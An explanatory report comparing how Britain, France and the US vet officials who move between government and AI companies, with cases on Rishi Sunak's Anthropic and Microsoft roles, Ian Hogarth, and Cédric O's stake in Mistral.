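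Britain introduced its Business Appointment Rules in 1975. For two years after leaving office, a former minister must ask for advice before accepting or announcing any job. Under the UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers*, the adviser considers three questions:

1. Could the job look like a reward for past favours?
2. Does the former minister know anything, such as competitors' trade secrets or unannounced policy, that would give the employer an unfair advantage?
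3. Is there any other reason for public concern connected with the person's old post?

The adviser weighs the answers against the public interest in letting politicians start new careers. Former ministers normally may not lobby the government for two years, and former Cabinet members are expected to wait at least three months before starting a job. The adviser can lengthen that wait to two years, keep the person away from parts of the employer's business or, in exceptional cases, call the job unsuitable. The advice stays confidential until someone announces the job or the person takes it.

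Until October 2025 the adviser was the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). Its letters about Sunak were among its last.

### Sunak's jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft

ACOBA notes that Sunak left office in July 2024. As prime minister, he had hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Anthropic approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. He described the role as paid, part-time work with the company's senior leadership on how economic and geopolitical trends affect technology, and likened it to an "internal think tank".

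ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak's Anthropic job assesses three risks, including that the job could look like a reward. The committee did not think it reasonably could. Sunak had met Anthropic once, at a round table in May 2023 that its chief executive attended, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to the company. Anthropic's agreements with the government came after he left office.

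The second risk was inside information. Much of what Sunak knew was out of date, because he had been out of office for 14 months and both the government and AI policy had changed. The committee still thought it would be hard to show that all of it was out of date.

The committee was more worried about influence, because governments were deciding how to regulate AI, companies were lobbying heavily, and a former prime minister could help them get access to government. Sunak had said he would have no contact with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf. The committee decided that if he ever started such contact, nothing could remove the impression of lobbying.

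The overlap with government business was greater at Microsoft, a major government supplier. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on that job values the company's agreement with the government's purchasing body at about £9 billion over five years. As prime minister, Sunak had also announced a £2.5 billion Microsoft investment in Britain. But his government had passed a competition law that could hurt the company, which makes the job look less like a reward.

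The committee set essentially the same five conditions for both jobs:

- Sunak may not use privileged information from his time in office.
- He may not lobby the government for the company, or use his contacts to win it funding or influence policy.
- He may not advise the company on bids or contracts with the government, or on anything relating directly to the government's work.
- He may advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and must avoid subjects where his own decisions as prime minister would create a conflict.
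- He may not initiate any contact with the government on the company's behalf.

The first condition has no end date. The other four lasted for two years from his last day as a minister.

The third and fourth conditions are much stricter than US law, which generally allows former officials to help behind the scenes. Sunak could not help Anthropic bid for a British government contract, even in a private meeting. The fourth condition would arguably also have kept him from advising the company on how to deal with the AI Security Institute, because he had founded it.

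These limits ended when the two years ran out in July 2026, about nine months after the letters. The appointment rules now let Sunak lobby ministers for either company, provided he doesn't use privileged information, but Parliament separately bans its members from paid lobbying.

Sunak told the committee that he would give his pay from both jobs to The Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded. The letters don't state how much the companies pay. Giving the money away answers the concern that he was profiting from his old office, but it doesn't affect what the companies gain from his knowledge or contacts.

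Anthropic promised in writing to keep Sunak's role separate from lobbying and to have other senior staff, such as members of its policy team, deal with the government. It had already recruited his former chief of staff, Lord Liam Booth-Smith, for a paid job in its external affairs team, which ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) to him covered. Booth-Smith had to go through the same kind of vetting, but the British rules, like the American ones, let a company send a colleague who has never worked in government to deal with officials instead.

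### Why Britain abolished the committee

Critics had long called ACOBA "toothless", according to Civil Service World's *Acoba abolished as McFadden sets out plans for Ethics and Integrity Commission*. The committee could advise former ministers and publish a letter if they ignored the advice, but it could not fine anyone or stop them from starting a job.

The case of Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, shows how this worked. ACOBA's *Correspondence to Viscount Camrose regarding breaches of the Rules* concerned two roles with initiatives of the Better Hiring Institute. The institute's website and LinkedIn posts had made both roles public before the committee gave its advice. At least one was unpaid, and Camrose told the committee that he had not taken up either. The committee published its letter to him but had little power to do more.

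In July 2025 the government announced that it would close the committee and divide its work. In the ministerial statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), it argued that the Civil Service Commission, which oversees recruitment to the civil service, should also oversee departures. People considering a government career would then know from the start what restrictions they might face when they left.

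ACOBA closed on October 13, 2025. Former ministers now apply to the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, Sir Laurie Magnus. The most senior civil servants and special advisers (ministers' political appointees) apply to the Civil Service Commission. A new Ethics and Integrity Commission oversees the whole standards system but doesn't vet jobs.

The government also added a financial penalty for ministers. Thomas-Symonds (2025), the Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that after a serious breach the prime minister may ask a former minister to return the severance payment received on leaving office. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, the payment equals three months' salary, and the government could not force anyone to repay it without new legislation. Repaying it would be a small loss for someone with a well-paid job at an AI company.

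The new system is quick. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026) considered 61 applications between October 13 and the end of March. Provisional advice took an average of 3.5 working days for low-risk applications, such as those for unpaid posts and charity roles, and 14.9 for the rest. If a former minister starts a job too early or ignores a condition, Magnus writes to them, generally publishes the letter, and may tell the prime minister. His annual report doesn't give the number of breaches or of jobs he found unsuitable.

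In July 2026 Britain's ethics watchdog, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, criticised the lack of meaningful sanctions for breaching the Business Appointment Rules, according to *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026). It recommended that the government explore penalties, including for employers, and publish a register of people and companies in serious breach. The commission had heard evidence that the rules could not be legally enforced without criminal sanctions, but it also warned that a more punitive system could deter talented people from public service.

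Penalties for employers could work well in AI, because a lab that wants government contracts has more to lose from an official finding of misconduct than a former minister has to lose from a critical letter. But no such penalty appears to be in force as of December 2026. In June, the Civil Service Commission opened a consultation on changing the rules, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules* (2026). In October, Doug Chalmers, chair of the Ethics and Integrity Commission, wrote in its *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that momentum for reform had slowed.

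Breaches are also hard to detect. Britain's register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby for clients, and Chalmers wrote that they account for 4 to 6 percent of lobbying. A former minister employed directly by a lab would not appear on the register.

### Ian Hogarth and investors who join the government

Ian Hogarth moved in the other direction. He was an investor in AI companies when Sunak's government made him chair of its AI taskforce in 2023. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute.

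The Business Appointment Rules cover people who leave government, so they did not apply to Hogarth's arrival. Ministers have a separate process for the investments they bring with them, but he was not a minister. So neither system determined what he had to sell or step back from.

The process for ministers still shows how Britain handles this kind of conflict. New ministers have 14 days to declare, in confidence, their financial interests and any relevant interests of close family. The head of the department and Magnus then advise on how to handle those interests. A minister who owns shares can sell them, hand them to a manager who makes decisions without telling the minister, or stay out of matters that affect them. Magnus considers the first two options particularly relevant in departments with broad economic influence, including the technology department, which oversees the AI Security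 Institute.

Blind management works for a portfolio of listed shares because the owner soon stops knowing what is in it. It would work much less well for a stake in a private AI lab. The manager may be unable to sell the stake for years, and the investor knows this, so he would have good reason to assume he still owned it.

Britain discloses less to the public about its ministers' finances than the United States does about its senior officials'. Magnus publishes a quarterly list of the interests he considers relevant to each minister's work, and the rest of the declaration stays confidential. MPs must also register shareholdings worth more than £70,000 or more than 15 percent of a company. A minister with £60,000 of shares in an AI lab would fall below both thresholds, so the public would learn of the stake only if Magnus judged it relevant. On the US form, officials must list any asset worth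 more than $1,000.

Information about people who are not ministers can be hard to find. In July 2026, the watchdog recommended that the Cabinet Office make officials' declared interests easier for the public to find and search.

### The French rules and O's consulting firm

In France, the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) reviews paid private work that a former minister wants to take within three years of leaving office. Its conditions are legally binding, unlike the British adviser's recommendations.

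The authority first considers whether taking the job could be a crime. Under article 432-13 of the criminal code, a former minister may not work for, advise or invest in a company if, in the previous three years, he or she supervised it, signed a contract with it or proposed official decisions about its business. The penalty is up to three years in prison and a €200,000 fine. The ban covers far more people than the US ban on bank examiners.

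The authority then considers whether the job could damage the government's independence or impartiality. Since a July 2024 law, it has also checked for the risk of foreign influence. A former minister whose new work might carry that risk has to consult the authority for five years instead of three.

The authority seldom blocks a job. According to HATVP's *Veille juridique mai juin 2025* (2025), it issued 639 opinions in 2024 and found 95.5 percent of the moves compatible with the person's public duties, so it turned down fewer than 30. It attached conditions about three-quarters of the time.

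O was responsible for digital policy from March 2019 until May 2022, apart from a short gap in July 2020. He then wanted to open a consulting firm. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) allowed it on four conditions:

- He could not work for, advise or invest in a company covered by article 432-13, or one closely tied to such a company.
- He could not provide services to the ministries for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs until May 20, 2025, or to the ministry for public accounts until July 2023.
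- He could not approach those ministries, for lobbying or anything else, until the same dates.
- He could not approach ministers who had served alongside him, or former ministerial staff he had worked with who still held public jobs, until three years after they stopped working together.

The authority told him to be especially careful with digital companies. It suggested, but did not require, that he consult it before taking on a client or buying a stake in that sector during the next three years.

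### O's stake in Mistral

O set up his firm, Nopeunteo, in July 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through the firm, and he advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. The chair of a parliamentary inquiry set out these facts at a hearing with O in May 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

The authority's restriction on O owning shares covered only companies he had dealt with as a minister, and Mistral did not exist until almost a year after he left. In 2022, the authority had applied the same reasoning to his consulting firm, saying he could not have taken an official decision about a company that had yet to be created. Press and campaign groups have sometimes overstated the restriction. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, wrote that O could not own shares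 in tech companies.

This gap is serious in an industry full of new companies, because a minister can shape policy for the whole sector, leave, and help found a company that benefits from it without having dealt with that company in office. A British adviser would face the same difficulty in judging whether the job was a reward for past favours.

It is less clear whether O should have gone back to the authority before joining Mistral. The 2022 opinion covered only the consulting work he had described, and any new professional activity within three years required a fresh application. But if Mistral was one more client and investment of his consulting firm, he could argue that he already had permission. No opinion specifically about Mistral appears to be public.

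Corporate Europe Observatory cited reports that the shares had earned O €23 million. "Earned" may be misleading, because an estimate based on a private company's latest funding round doesn't show that he received any money. Mistral's value has risen sharply since then, reaching $24 billion in a 2026 funding round, according to Euronext's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. The authority's published opinions on O don't mention the size of his stake or what he paid for it.

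The French state has a stake in Mistral too. Electron Libre's *The BPI's Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* reported that the public investment bank had put money into the company's first two funding rounds and kept the amounts confidential. The article said O's involvement made the secrecy more worrying, but that is not evidence that he asked the bank to invest.

### The argument over the EU AI Act

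In 2023 EU negotiators were debating whether the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, should regulate the most powerful general-purpose models. O publicly argued that it should not while he was a shareholder in Mistral, which built such models and was also sceptical of the rules.

Critics saw a reversal in Cédric O's position on regulation. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted him as saying, when he was a minister, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." At the 2026 hearing, Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, told him that people don't speak in quite the same way when they represent a company as when they represent the state.

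O replied under oath that his positions had not changed at all. He said the provisions he opposed entered the debate only in September 2023, long after he had left government. He would not object to strict obligations for risky uses of AI or for companies with very large numbers of users, he said, but it made no sense to regulate a technology according to its power. He compared this to regulating hammers instead of banning people from hitting each other with them. He also regretted the delay to the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as products for children, although those rules would burden his current company, which sells AI education products to parents.

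His explanation is consistent, since a politician can want more regulation of large platforms and less of AI models. The quotation doesn't show which he had in mind. But whether he met the authority's conditions depended on whom he contacted, not on his sincerity.

The conditions restricted O's contact with French ministries, ministers and their staff. They do not appear to cover public statements, meetings with EU institutions in Brussels or private advice to Mistral's other executives. O would have broken them if he had approached the economy ministry about France's position on the Act. The ban applied throughout his time as Mistral's public-affairs adviser and for 15 months afterward. The US ban on senior employees would have expired in May 2023, about a month after he co-founded the company.

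O also sat on an advisory committee on generative AI that the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, had set up, as did Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. The conditions did not list the prime minister's office among the ministries that O could not serve. He could not approach Borne, because she had been in government with him, but accepting a seat on her committee is arguably different. Even so, it was odd for the government to give an official advisory role to someone it was supposed to protect its own ministries from.

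In June 2024 the authority confirmed that it had opened a file on O, after months of questions about his career since leaving office, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). No finding or penalty appears to be public. At the hearing, O answered the charge that he had changed his views, not a specific allegation that he had broken the authority's conditions.

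The authority later approved two more jobs for him. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) let him join the board of Solocal, a digital services company, and HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) let him run and partly own the education company. Both renewed the limits on contact with his former ministries. Neither approval clears him over Mistral, because each covers only the job he described.

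The authority also relies on what applicants tell it. In the Solocal opinion, it ruled out the risk of a crime on the basis of O's own statement that he had taken no relevant decision about the company as a minister, though it noted that a criminal court could disagree. The authority promised to monitor his compliance with the conditions, but it has since acknowledged in a review (HATVP, 2026) that its follow-up on conditions could be improved. Its president told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale that a new unit, which searches publicly available information, should help.

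### The three systems compared

| | United States | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Congress sets the same bans for everyone of a given rank; agency ethics offices advise individuals | Independent Adviser for former ministers, Civil Service Commission for the most senior officials, departments for the rest | HATVP for former ministers; for civil servants, HATVP or the employer |
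| **What is published** | The law, but usually not the advice to an individual | For former ministers, the adviser's letter once the job starts or becomes public | HATVP opinions such as the three on O |
| **Can a job be refused?** | Generally no, apart from narrow bans for some bank examiners and procurement officials | The adviser can call it unsuitable or advise a wait of up to two years, but can't enforce this | Yes, and the decision is binding |
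| **What happens after a breach** | Possible prison, fines or civil penalties, though cases are rare | A published letter; the prime minister may ask a former minister to repay severance | HATVP monitors its conditions; breaking article 432-13 is a crime |

The greatest advantage of examining each job is that it creates a public record. Anyone can read what Sunak told ACOBA, what Anthropic promised and why the committee was worried. Kelly also joined Anthropic, but outsiders have to work out her restrictions from the statute and her job description. A published letter also helps journalists and the company's competitors notice a breach, which partly makes up for weak enforcement.

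The French system is stricter on paper, particularly for civil servants. The authority's refusals and conditions bind both the official and the government, and the authority sends them to the new employer, according to *CE 6 juin 2025 n° 488100* (2025), a ruling by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. A lab that hires a French official therefore can't claim it didn't know about the conditions. But if the authority gives no opinion within two months, the law treats its silence as approval.

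Independent vetting mostly covers the most senior people. The Civil Service Commission advises only officials at director general level and above, according to its *Advising on exits* (2025), and departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves. France likewise leaves a large share of decisions to the official's employer. Sunak, who had met Anthropic once at a round table, had to satisfy an independent committee. But a researcher at the AI Security Institute who had spent months testing Anthropic's models would normally need only their department's approval.
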